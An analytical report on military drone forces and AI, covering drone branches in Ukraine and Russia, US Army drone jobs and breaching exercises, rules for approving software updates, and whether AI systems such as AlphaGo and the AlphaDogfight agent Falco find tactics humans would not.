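Senate staff named Ukraine as one inspiration for their plan. In February 2024, Ukraine announced its Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch equal in rank to the army or navy. Russia formed a branch with the same name in 2025. Both countries were already using drones on a huge scale before they had a separate branch for them.

Ukraine also kept drones in its ordinary brigades. The pilot in the 110th brigade and the Khartiia drone commander who complained about AI targeting both served in such brigades. The 412th, whose officer said the military had been waiting for swarms, belongs to the separate branch. The branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, has said it has about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel but destroys about a third of the targets.

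Taken at face value, those figures make the branch's members about 25 times as productive as everyone else, but "everyone else" includes medics, cooks and the infantry who hold the trenches. A fairer comparison would be with drone crews in ordinary brigades who have the same drones and work on the same part of the front. The branch also attracts experienced units, and Brovdi has an interest in advertising its results. The figures suggest that concentrated drone units can do a great deal of damage with few people, but they don't show that the same crews would do less inside ordinary brigades.

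Russia set up an elite drone centre before it created a drone branch. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov established the centre, Rubikon, in 2024 to develop drones, train crews and send its own detachments to the most important sectors. It grew to several thousand people. Its crews became known for attacking supply vehicles and hunting Ukrainian drone pilots, which can put many drones out of action at once. Other Russian units could then copy methods Rubikon had tried in combat.

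Rubikon's best-known success came in early 2025 in Russia's Kursk region, where its drones attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops. In March, Ukraine lost most of the ground it held there. Russian and North Korean infantry were attacking at the same time, so nobody can say how much Rubikon contributed. Still, Rubikon moved many skilled pilots to one decisive stretch of road, which a central pool can do and scattered crews cannot.

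Neither country offers much evidence about swarms. Most of their drones still have one pilot each, and a structure that suits thousands of pilots may not suit a few operators who each control many drones. If one person could command a hundred drones, a brigade would need far fewer pilots, which would weaken the case for a large separate branch. But the need for shared software would grow, which would be a reason to have a strong central organisation to write it.

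### China's machine-centred aim

Some Chinese military writers want to go beyond adding drones to human units. They describe a future force in which machines do most of the fighting and people support them. The university test in which one soldier supposedly controlled more than 200 drones fits this aim.

China has not created a drone branch. In April 2024 it reorganised its forces and set up separate arms for space, cyber operations and information support, but none for unmanned systems. Other evidence also suggests that drones are being spread through existing forces. Morris and colleagues found that the annual training requirements include drone warfare, and Ditter found swarm research scattered across many institutions. This is consistent with China's aim, because a military that expects machines to do most of the fighting everywhere has little reason to put them in a separate branch.

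The aim is better evidence of what Chinese writers want than of how any unit is organised today. It also doesn't mean a force with few people, since the 200 quadcopters in the earlier example needed 37 people for batteries and approvals alone. China could reduce that number by using longer-lasting drones or by dropping human approval, but only dropping approval would change who decides on an attack.

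### Money, organisation and careers

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Almost everyone adopts an innovation that is cheap and requires little change, while rich countries are the first to get one that is expensive but fits existing habits. Very few navies mastered aircraft carriers, which required both a lot of money and major reorganisation. The most disruptive innovations are cheap but require difficult organisational changes, because a young or flexible organisation can then overtake a richer one that resists change.

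Small swarms look cheap but hard to absorb. Three quadcopters with good software cost far less than a fighter jet, but they require new crews, new orders and a new division of responsibility. Horowitz's theory would therefore predict that Ukraine could adopt them faster than the United States, and Ukraine did. The theory also suggests that the $54.6 billion request addresses America's smaller problem, funding. Autonomous Warfare Command at least addresses the larger one, organisation.

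Russia fits this pattern less well. Its armed forces are old, large and hierarchical, yet Rubikon became a serious threat within about a year. War probably explains this, since heavy losses can force changes that an organisation would resist in peacetime. Although a single drone is cheap, the war destroys so many that the total cost is high and depends on factories. Swarms of 200 with jam-resistant radios may be expensive as well as hard for armed forces to absorb. In that case the United States and China would have the advantage, and Ukraine's early lead would be a poor guide to who masters large swarms.

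In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argues that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers create a new route to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. One of his examples is American naval aviation between the world wars. Admiral William Moffett had commanded a battleship, which gave him standing with other admirals, and he made sure that naval pilots could be promoted. From 1926 the law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. Change of this kind takes about a generation, because the young officers have to become admirals first.

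Britain's experience in the same period shows the risk of a separate branch. In 1918 Britain merged its naval air arm into the new Royal Air Force. Pilots gained their own service, but the Royal Navy lost most of its experienced aviators and had few senior officers left to argue for carriers. An army could lose its drone expertise in the same way if every ambitious drone officer left to join a drone branch. This is a reason to favour the American plan's service components, provided that officers can move between them and ordinary units without damaging their careers.

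Hegseth's plan follows part of Rosen's advice. The first commander will have risen by an older route, as Moffett did, because no drone officer has had time to earn four stars. Hegseth also promised "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". But the two Army specialities that Telle expanded are for enlisted soldiers and warrant officers, who are technical experts and do not normally become generals. They will give the Army skilled operators, but they will not give drone warfare its own advocates among the generals. Project Agincourt cannot produce a generation of officers by October 2027 either.

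Ukraine moved much faster than Rosen's peacetime model suggests. Brovdi was a grain trader who volunteered in 2022, built a drone unit and took command of the whole branch in June 2025. Rosen treats wartime innovation separately and argues that its main difficulty is measurement, because a force can keep improving by a standard that no longer has much to do with winning. Project Agincourt's standard is speed of delivery. It could meet that standard with drones that reach a battalion quickly but cannot coordinate with the battalion next to it.

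## Jobs, training and the speed of change inside units

A drone that reaches a battalion quickly may not stay useful for long, because the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage. The battalion then has to change its drones, the way it operates, or both. It needs people who can modify drones as well as fly them, and someone has to decide which modifications they may make.

### How a lesson becomes a changed drone

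Heorhii Volkov, the Ukrainian drone commander quoted earlier, said that AI targeting software could mistake puddles for vehicles. Correcting a fault like this takes six steps:

1. A crew notices a drone diving at puddles and saves the video.
2. The crew sends the video to the developer, with the software version, the height and the weather. Without the version number, engineers may hunt for a fault they have already fixed.
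3. The engineers label the puddles in the footage and retrain the software. They could instead add a thermal camera, but then someone has to fit one to every drone.
4. They run the old and new versions on the same recordings. They have to include real trucks, because software that has learned to ignore puddles may also ignore a muddy truck.
5. They release the new version, ideally to a few crews before everyone else.
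6. The crews learn what has changed, including any new weaknesses.

Software updates are harder to release to a swarm. When drones bid for tasks in an auction, their bids are comparable only if every drone calculates them the same way. A unit may therefore have to update the whole swarm at once, which would also give every drone any new fault at the same time.

Ukrainian crews and manufacturers commonly describe an update cycle of a few weeks to about three months, with small software fixes taking days. They save a lot of time by talking directly to each other and trying changes on the next mission, so the first realistic test is often a real attack.

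Most American figures cover only part of the cycle. In June 2026, Oregon National Guard engineers used a heavy drone to drop an explosive tube on a wire obstacle. The manufacturer had about six weeks to develop the airframe, according to Soldier Systems Daily, but Army Times' *The US Army goes into the breach* reports that the battalion's drone working group had spent months on the project. In an April exercise, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried having one soldier fly three drones, which its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said "didn't work that well". By June, one of his companies was flying three to five drones per operator with fewer problems, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026).

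In the slowest example, the United States sent a robotic obstacle-clearing vehicle to Ukraine in 2025 without any protection against drones. Command Sergeant Major Corey Wilkens of the 20th Engineer Brigade said the experience had shown that the vehicle needed protection (Roaten, *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*). The brigade first tried a counter-drone system in August 2026.

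| Change | Reported time | Part of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Drone changes in Ukraine | Days to about three months | Usually all of it, with little testing |
| Airframe for the Oregon drone | About six weeks | Building the hardware |
| More drones per operator in the 101st | About two months | From a poor trial to a better one |
| Drone protection for the breaching vehicle | About 8 to 19 months | From sending the old vehicle to testing the new one |

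The last figure is a range because the vehicle could have gone to Ukraine at any time in 2025. The engineers also moved to a larger vehicle, so not all of that time went into the turret. Some repairs are much quicker. The Washington Times (2026) describes "weekly spin cycles" in the US Army and soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division printing new drone frames when the old ones broke. A printed frame doesn't change what the drone attacks, so soldiers can skip most of the six steps.

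### Project Sandhills 2.0

The counter-drone test was part of an effort to take soldiers out of the "breach", the path that engineers open through mines and wire under enemy fire. American doctrine plans for 50 per cent casualties in a deliberate breach, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers test drone-delivered breach capability*. The commander of XVIII Airborne Corps asked the 20th Engineer Brigade to find an alternative, and the Sandhills Project began in late 2022 (Military Times, *How the Army plans to remove soldiers from the deadly breach*, 2024). The military media service DVIDS described a "Sandhills Project 3.0" in July 2024, so "2.0" seems to mean the second generation of vehicle rather than the second event.

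Sandhills 2.0 ran from 17 to 28 August 2026 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Its main equipment was four Ford F-250 pickup trucks with self-driving software from Forterra. Two of them carried a turret called Edda, which shoots drones with a shotgun. The engineers also had a line charge, a long explosive that a rocket throws across a minefield. A container launched small Bumblebee drones, and software looked for mines in pictures from other drones.

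On one lane, soldiers drew digital routes and sent the trucks along them to clear the obstacles. On another, they launched drones to watch the area, a turret shot down target drones, and a vehicle fired a line charge. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), the Army's own account, reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles and the turret hit drones within seconds. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) reports that a journalist on the range saw the turret destroy two targets.

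These accounts describe no failures, though twelve days with new equipment almost certainly produced some. The Army published its account two days before the exercise ended and didn't say how many attempts, misses or stuck vehicles there were. The Army says the exercise included drone swarms but doesn't describe the drones dividing up any work. The Bumblebees took off one after another, and soldiers planned their missions beforehand.

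A person authorises the turret to fire, but its maker gives its range as 10 to 100 metres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that range in just over three seconds. The turret's microphones may detect the drone before it comes into range. But if several drones arrive together, the operator will probably have to authorise firing by switching the turret on rather than by approving each shot.

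In an exercise in Louisiana in April, soldiers of the 101st Airborne used robots to breach a simulated enemy's defences. They sent 25 attack drones against bunkers and wire in waves of five, while other drones hit jammers and dropped smoke. Two ground robots then brought explosives forward. The whole breach used 35 drones and cost less than three artillery barrages, Bell said in DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026). When the riflemen arrived, they met no resistance. But every drone needed its own operator, the ground robots needed to get better at crossing rough terrain, and Bell worried about running out of drones. Because the enemy was simulated, the exercise provides little evidence about how well the robots would survive real defences.

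The 20th Engineer Brigade planned to take its equipment to a larger exercise in California in the autumn, according to Biesecker's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*. Oliverio's *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that in July the Army also chose four companies to build prototypes for a related breaching programme, with an assessment due in early 2027.

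### New occupations

The US Army is creating jobs for people who fly drones, people who alter them and people who write their software.

| Occupation | Rank | Training | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone specialist (15X) | Enlisted soldier | 15 weeks | Assemble, repair and fly drones |
| Robotics technician (390A) | Warrant officer | 19 weeks | Advise commanders; build and program robots |
| Software operations (28A and 280A) | Officer and warrant officer | 12 months on a software team for one group | Develop and run software |
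| AI and machine learning (49B) | Officer | Graduate-level study | Build, deploy and maintain AI systems |

The 15X is the largest of the drone jobs. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army had trained 250 soldiers for it by the end of August 2026 and expected to reach 770 by the end of the year. At about 30 graduates a week, that target is realistic. Instructors have to revise the course for every class to keep up with changes in the drones. If a drone's software changed weekly, it would go through 15 versions during a soldier's training. Instructors therefore try to produce a "jack of all trades" who can learn an unfamiliar drone quickly.

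The first ten robotics technicians graduated on 2 October. At the end of the course, they had to design, print and program a robot under field conditions (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). Chief Warrant Officer 5 Michael Updike, who designed the programme, said that headquarters at brigade level and above did not understand how to fit robots into operations (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). The ten will start in special operations, and one is already teaching the next class. Even if all ten went to the regular Army, there would be too few for each of the 11 divisions Bell counted to have one.

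Special operations forces also run separate courses for operators, who fly and maintain robots, and integrators, who can take apart, modify and rebuild them. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes the integrators' course, which lasts 18 weeks and ends with a two-week exercise against an opposing force that is free to choose its own tactics. This tests adaptation better than a fixed demonstration, because the opponent can respond to whatever the students build.

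The Army created the software jobs partly to keep people. It had been losing sergeants with these skills to industry, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*. Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025) reports that officers who transfer to the AI path, which the Army announced in December 2025, must serve for three years after their training. That path gives officers a technical career but doesn't prepare them to command combat units, so it may not produce the senior advocates that Rosen thought an innovation needs.

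Many drone operators still do that work on top of another job. A battalion operations officer from the 82nd Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in August 2026, calls this "fundamentally inadequate" and wants drone operation to be a career within the infantry and armour. According to *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* (Terrill, 2026), the Defense Innovation Unit set out in October to create a standing registry of drone operators across the services. This suggests the Pentagon had no easy way to find them.

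### Engineers and contractors beside the operators

Contractors worked beside the soldiers at Fort Bragg, and a crew from Safe Pro AI searched the drone pictures for mines. This speeds up fixes, since soldiers may be able to report problems directly to the person who wrote the software. But the exercise tested the equipment with its makers present. A battalion in combat may have to run it without them, because contractors can go home and an enemy can attack a repair site.

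Trained soldiers can only partly replace contractors. A robotics technician can write a program, but changing a company's software may require source code that only the company has. Soldiers also can't replace factories. Bell said soldiers needed about a day to make two of the division's $750 drones, and he spoke of needing 1,000 a week. If he meant that one soldier could make two a day, making 1,000 a week would take about 70 soldiers working every day.

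### Fewer operators, more checking

If one operator could control five drones, each wave in Bell's breach would have needed one person instead of five. Bell eventually wants one operator to control as many as 30. Much of the work will move from flying drones to checking what they find, so not all the people this frees will become riflemen. The 82nd Airborne officer reports that one processor at a launch site could take in up to 20 video and sensor feeds. Across a brigade, that could mean hundreds of feeds and even more possible targets. Software would rank the targets before people looked at them.

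Junior leaders may lose some of the practice their jobs are meant to give them. A lieutenant learns to lead by looking after thirty tired people, and gets much less of that experience from supervising an operator with thirty drones. The lieutenant must now also learn when to trust a machine's recommendation, when to question it and when to override it. The 82nd Airborne officer wants military schools to teach this at every level.

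Staff officers face a similar change. In Bell's brigade, each staff member built an AI assistant, and the intelligence staff's assistant processed about 25,000 battlefield reports. One person spending a minute on each report would need 52 eight-hour days to read them all. Nobody could check the result by repeating the work, so the staff would have to check samples. Young officers who had never done the work by hand might not know which mistakes to look for. Bell insisted that his soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it".

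### Accepting and resisting machines

New jobs achieve little if soldiers don't want to use the machines. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian Army officers about working with autonomous systems. They argue that officers' shared beliefs influence both how useful a technology seems and how hard it is to introduce. They cite the French Army of 1940, whose tanks were in many respects better than Germany's. French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out armoured offensives, so they dismissed such offensives.

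Neads and colleagues also cite research which found that junior American officers were often too busy learning their trade to take much interest in innovation, while reform-minded senior commanders were pivotal to some recent changes. This contradicts the common view that young officers welcome change and older ones resist it, and it supports giving a respected commander responsibility for new methods, as Bell had in his brigade. The interviews themselves are weaker evidence about life in a platoon, because the most junior officer interviewed was a major. The lieutenants, sergeants and privates who would work beside the machines every day may think differently.

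Volkov's crew in Ukraine trusted the targeting software only to finish off targets that were already burning. Such selective trust is probably healthier than general enthusiasm, but it depends on knowing the software's weaknesses, which an update can change. If a new version recognises intact vehicles but confuses burning ones with campfires, the crew's sensible habit becomes dangerous even though nobody has been careless.

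### Who may change the software

Most approval procedures assume that equipment stays the same. Soldiers still use a rifle design ten years after officials test and approve it. Within a week, however, new software can change what a drone attacks. If a full review takes six months and a new version comes out every week, the version that reviewers approve will be 26 releases old.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing after changes, including regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Senior officials may also have to review the weapon again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial. A developer may see adding a few thousand training pictures as routine maintenance, even though they can change which vehicles a drone attacks.

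Nobody is ideally placed to decide whether to approve a software update. The developer understands the code but wants the customer to keep buying it. The commander is responsible for the mission but may need the update tonight and cannot judge the code. The unit's technician can judge it better, but the commander writes the technician's performance reports. An independent office has fewer conflicts of interest but is slower and may know little about local conditions.

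One solution is to sort updates by what they can change. A crew could choose a new radio frequency without approval, and a technician could approve a new search pattern after trying it on a range. Any update that affects which objects the drone may attack would go to a tester outside both the unit and the company. Engineers who have just fixed a problem with puddles will naturally test the software on puddles, while an outside tester is more likely to try other objects, such as a school bus.

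The US Army is training people to modify robots faster than it is explaining who may approve the changes. Published descriptions of the robotics technician's job include programming and advising commanders, but not approving a new target recogniser. The 82nd Airborne officer expects soldiers at the front to update such software themselves. The article calls for "appropriate authorities" and effective oversight without naming who would approve an update or retest the drone.

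### When practice runs ahead of the rules

Many useful changes start in units, before anyone has written doctrine for them. A battalion commander set up the Oregon drone working group, and the 101st Airborne made more than half of Bell's 228 attack drones itself. *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026) reports that engineers at Fort Hood in Texas brought robots still under test into large manoeuvre exercises.

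Safeguards can disappear in the same way. Suppose a rule requires a test flight after every update. One night the enemy changes its jamming, and a crew loads a correction, attacks without testing it, and succeeds. Another crew skips the test on a quiet day, and a month later instructors are teaching new arrivals the shorter procedure. The new arrivals don't know they are breaking a rule, and whoever revises the manual may write down what everyone already does.

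The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights and gradually came to accept it because the shuttle kept returning safely. Drone crews could make the same mistake after a run of successful missions, which is weak evidence that there is no rare fault.

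The human role in an attack can also shrink this way. Swarmer moved from having pilots fire to having software match drones to targets. The change may well have improved results, but it also shows how quickly people can stop thinking of a decision as theirs. Headquarters can notice such changes earlier if every drone records its software version and whether a person approved the attack.

### The cost of waiting

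Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose an update would save two soldiers a week and formal testing takes eight weeks. Waiting for the tests would mean 16 more deaths, which is justified only if testing is likely to prevent greater harm. Colonel Tom Monaghan, who directs an Army innovation unit, made a similar point at Fort Bragg: "Something that's good enough 100% tomorrow isn't good if we're leaving today."

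This argument is hard to dismiss because planners assume 50 per cent casualties in a breach. That figure is a planning assumption, not a measured average, and robots would prevent those casualties only if they work under fire. But an army that rejects an imperfect robot may have to send soldiers instead, so it should compare the robot's failings with the harm those soldiers would suffer rather than with a perfect machine.

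A long delay in approving an update is hard to defend when the update restores a jammed video link, since this usually makes it easier for an operator to see the target. Delay is much easier to defend for a new target recogniser, because a bad one may kill civilians, who have no say in the process. Delay mostly harms the army's own soldiers, whose commanders can demand faster approval.

Armies can reduce the delay without dropping the tests. They can run the new software alongside the old, recording which targets it would have chosen while the old version stays in control. They can then release it to one whole swarm, keep the previous version ready and set an expiry date for the temporary approval. This works best when the unit has enough drones to hold some back and enough people to study the recordings, and a unit under heavy attack may have neither.

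## The claim that AI finds tactics humans would not

A trained system can fight well in ways its makers did not expect. Several writers on military AI think this will be one of the technology's main advantages. They claim that AI will find effective actions that competent officers would not have chosen, and might well have rejected if someone had suggested them.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson uses the term "unpredictable brilliance" for actions that experts would reject beforehand but that turn out to be very good. He expects much of AI's battlefield advantage to come from such actions, especially from plans that software recommends to headquarters.

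In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) makes the broader, more cautious claim that AI fights differently from people. He counts speed, precision and coordination among its advantages, as well as new strategies. He also warns that small changes in the rules can make AI perform badly, and that the specific tactics that win games would not carry over to combat.

Some officers want to look for such actions. Major Michael Kim won a US Army writing contest with a proposal to have AI fight millions of simulated battles in search of a military "move 37", named after a famous move in the board game Go. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), by a professor at the US Army War College and a serving officer, argues that the more creative an AI's plan is, the harder commanders will find it to understand.

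### Four meanings of "humans would not"

The claim can mean four different things:

- Humans rarely make this choice, although they could.
- Humans cannot physically carry it out.
- Humans cannot explain why it works, even afterwards.
- No single machine chose it, because it arose from the interaction of several.

These meanings need different evidence. A robot can shoot more accurately than any pilot without using a better tactic. A commander can also fully understand an attack without being able to fly it.

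None of the four implies that the action is good. In the earlier auction example, one jammed link sent two drones to the same radar and none to the truck. No drone selected that allocation, and it was a mistake.

### Move 37

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players normally avoid this kind of move so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the edge.

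According to Simpson, one commentator called the move "totally unthinkable", and Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, said his first thought was "it's just bad". Fan Hui later said that the move had connected all the earlier stones into a network. AlphaGo won the game and won the match four games to one.

AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It could do so because its designers had first trained it to predict human play from about 30 million expert moves. The estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely.

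Two features of AlphaGo's design explain why it would play such a move. One is self-play on a huge scale. A typical Go game offers about 250 choices a turn for 150 turns, or roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible games, which is far too many to check. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from each position. It then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against itself repeatedly and keeping human habits only if they helped it win.

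A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself, more than a person playing ten games a day could play in 1,300 years. It then beat the original version 100–0.

AlphaGo also maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. Human players tend to build a large lead, partly because it is usually safe. AlphaGo could exploit the cases where that rule of thumb failed.

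Simpson notes that whether designers reward the margin of victory matters little in Go, but that the choice of goal could matter enormously in real life. Software that maximised only the chance of holding a town until Friday would rate holding it with ten soldiers left as highly as holding it with a thousand.

AlphaGo's Move 37 is a good example of a move that humans rarely make, but any player could have made it, and experts could explain much of its value afterwards. Scharre reports that people do not understand some of AlphaGo's opening moves, so those are better examples of choices humans cannot explain.

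### Poker and video games

Programs have also surprised experts in games with hidden information. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over twenty days. It sometimes bet twenty times the amount already in the pot, and one of the losing players said no human could split bets into several sizes the way it did.

Dario Wünsch, a professional player of StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding an army, said that DeepMind's AlphaStar had shown him strategies he "hadn't thought of before". OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a team fighting game, with a separate agent controlling each of its five characters. The agents timed joint attacks to do just enough damage to kill an enemy, even though their designers had slowed their reactions to human speed. This coordination arose partly from the agents' interaction, but it was not an accident, because the designers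 had also trained them as a team.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known military example comes from a 2020 contest that DARPA ran to find out whether AI could learn the basic manoeuvres of a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Eight teams entered, ranging from a four-person firm to the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues describe the set-up, which their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built. Software simulated two F-16 fighters faster than real time, and each team's program, or agent, controlled one aircraft's throttle, stick and rudder. The laboratory also trained its own agents as practice opponents. The best of these learned by fighting earlier versions of itself, and it met the stronger versions more often. Early in the contest, the teams' agents repeatedly flew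 into the ground.

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the final against Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent, Falco, turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired head-on and swerved away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. Against other programs, the agent scored 213 kills and lost 16 times.

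On 20 August 2020 Falco fought an Air Force pilot known by the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the weapons instructor course, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. He wore a virtual-reality headset, and the five fights began from neutral positions at different altitudes. Falco won all five, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met, and Banger never fired a shot. In the last fight he survived several passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. (Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA and DeMay and colleagues both give 5–0.)

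In training, pilots are normally not allowed to attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. These rules prevent collisions, and in combat a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. A head-on shot at that range is also extremely hard. If two jets fly towards each other at 200 metres a second each, the gap between them shrinks from 500 feet to 100 feet in about 0.3 seconds, and a person needs most of that time to react.

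Falco's head-on attack is therefore mainly an example of a tactic humans cannot carry out reliably. The training rule shows that pilots had already imagined it and judged it too dangerous, although the Center for Public Integrity called Heron's plan "unimaginable for human pilots". Falco learned the tactic without anyone programming it in, which is an achievement, but it did not find a tactic that experts had never considered.

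The attack is also more appealing when the attacker has less to lose. An air force might gladly risk a cheap uncrewed jet to destroy an expensive crewed one, but it would be more reluctant to risk a pilot. Falco risked only defeat, which explains some of the attack's apparent novelty.

Fast reactions alone don't explain Falco's success, because the programs it beat had no human reflexes to slow them down. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since Falco would have won all five fights only about 3 per cent of the time if it and Banger had been equally good. But this was one pilot in a simulator, and the rules helped Falco. It received perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in real combat. Its designers had also not yet trained it to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*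 (2024). Even Ben Bell of Heron said in Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the contest's format had put Banger at a disadvantage. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Colonel Dan Javorsek praised the AI's skill "in this limited environment".

The table compares these cases, and the failed auction, under the four meanings.

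| Case | Rare among humans | Beyond human ability | Hard to explain afterwards | Arose from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Some AlphaGo openings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Libratus's bet sizes | Yes | Largely | Partly | No |
| OpenAI Five's joint attacks | Yes | Largely | No | Partly |
| Falco's head-on attacks | Yes | Largely | No | No |
| Two drones sent to one radar | No | No | No | Yes |

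### AI in real fighters

In December 2022, AI began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the aircraft fought a real F-16 with a human pilot for the first time. Two pilots sat in the AI-controlled jet for safety.

Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won, but did say that gaps remained between simulation and reality. Colonel James Valpiani, who then headed the Air Force's test pilot school, added that the agents had shown "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see". This is the closest the officials came to reporting an unexpected tactic, but Valpiani did not describe the behaviours or say whether they were effective.

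Valpiani also said that trust depends on whether an agent achieves its objectives while following the norms that human pilots learn. An agent that keeps 500 feet from other aircraft cannot use Falco's tactic, which involves passes at 100 feet. Safety rules for training flights may therefore keep observers from seeing some of what an agent could do in war.

Later flights have removed some of the artificial conditions of 2020. In May 2024 the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In July 2026 DARPA announced that AI was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet (DARPA, 2026). The following month, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) described the X-62A using an infrared sensor to steer itself into position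 against a real T-38 jet. That test is more relevant to combat than its modest manoeuvres suggest, because the AI had to work from sensor data instead of perfect information.

On 26 October 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44A Fury jets flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under AI control for the first time, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

Long-range combat may be a better place to look for new tactics than dogfights. Aircraft beyond visual range fire missiles at opponents they detect only through sensors, so hiding and deception matter more than in a dogfight, and reflexes less. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes long-range combat as the next step, now that AI routinely flies mock dogfights. Testing began earlier in Sweden, where an AI agent called Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D on 3 June 2025, according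 to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft by itself and cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles.

These flights show that AI can control real fighters in increasingly difficult situations. They provide little evidence that it has found a tactic experts had missed, because the published accounts describe what the aircraft did but do not compare it with what pilots would have tried.

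### The search for new tactics

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two research programmes that look for new tactics directly. DARPA's Gamebreaker, launched in 2020, had AI look for imbalances in commercial war games, in the hope of finding strategies that human commanders overlook. GhostPlay, a German project, simulates drone swarms attacking air defences while another AI tries to improve the defence. The paper explains what the two projects are for, but does not name a tactic that either has found.

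Recent studies of learned swarm behaviour mostly don't test whether humans would have found the same tactics. The 2026 pursuit study described earlier, in which simulated drones learned to surround a moving target, compared its success rates with those of other methods, but a manoeuvre that officers already know can also have a high success rate. To show that a tactic was new, researchers would have to ask experts what they would do, and what they thought of the machine's choice, before anyone saw the result. In the Go match, this happened almost by accident because commentators were giving their opinions live.

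### The argument from games to war

There is no clear military example of AI finding tactics that humans would not, so the claim depends heavily on a comparison with games. AI finds strong and unexpected moves in games because they have fixed rules, a known score and an accurate simulator, and are easy to repeat. The argument is that war is similar enough for AI to find such moves there too.

The rules of war are much less stable than those of a game such as Go, because an enemy can introduce a new jammer or decoy. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games, yet its engineers had to modify it whenever the game's developer added characters or changed the map. When an audience once chose a poor team for it, it kept using its familiar tactics and played badly. Physics stays the same, however, and a jet's turning circle and a missile's range change slowly, so it should be easier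 for AI to keep an advantage in tasks that depend mostly on these.

Tactics are harder to score for a platoon holding a bridge than in a dogfight, where an aircraft either survives or gets shot down. The platoon's commander has to weigh time gained against soldiers lost and civilians endangered, and a poor formula for combining these can reward senseless tactics.

*Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* (Rowe and Skalnes, 2019) describes a program that searched about 1.4 million combinations of vehicle properties for designs that might surprise the US military. The program rated them by rarity, cost, effectiveness and novelty. The top design on one list was a ten-kilogram steel plate in space, with a volume of 125 cubic metres and a one-horsepower engine. Its average density would be about a fifteenth that of air at sea level.

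Rowe and Skalnes meant the list as a source of ideas for human experts, and they conceded that their method was "not truly creative". They wrote that it might have picked out a small boat full of explosives, but that a person would still have had to think of driving the boat up to a warship. Attackers did something similar to the USS Cole in 2000.

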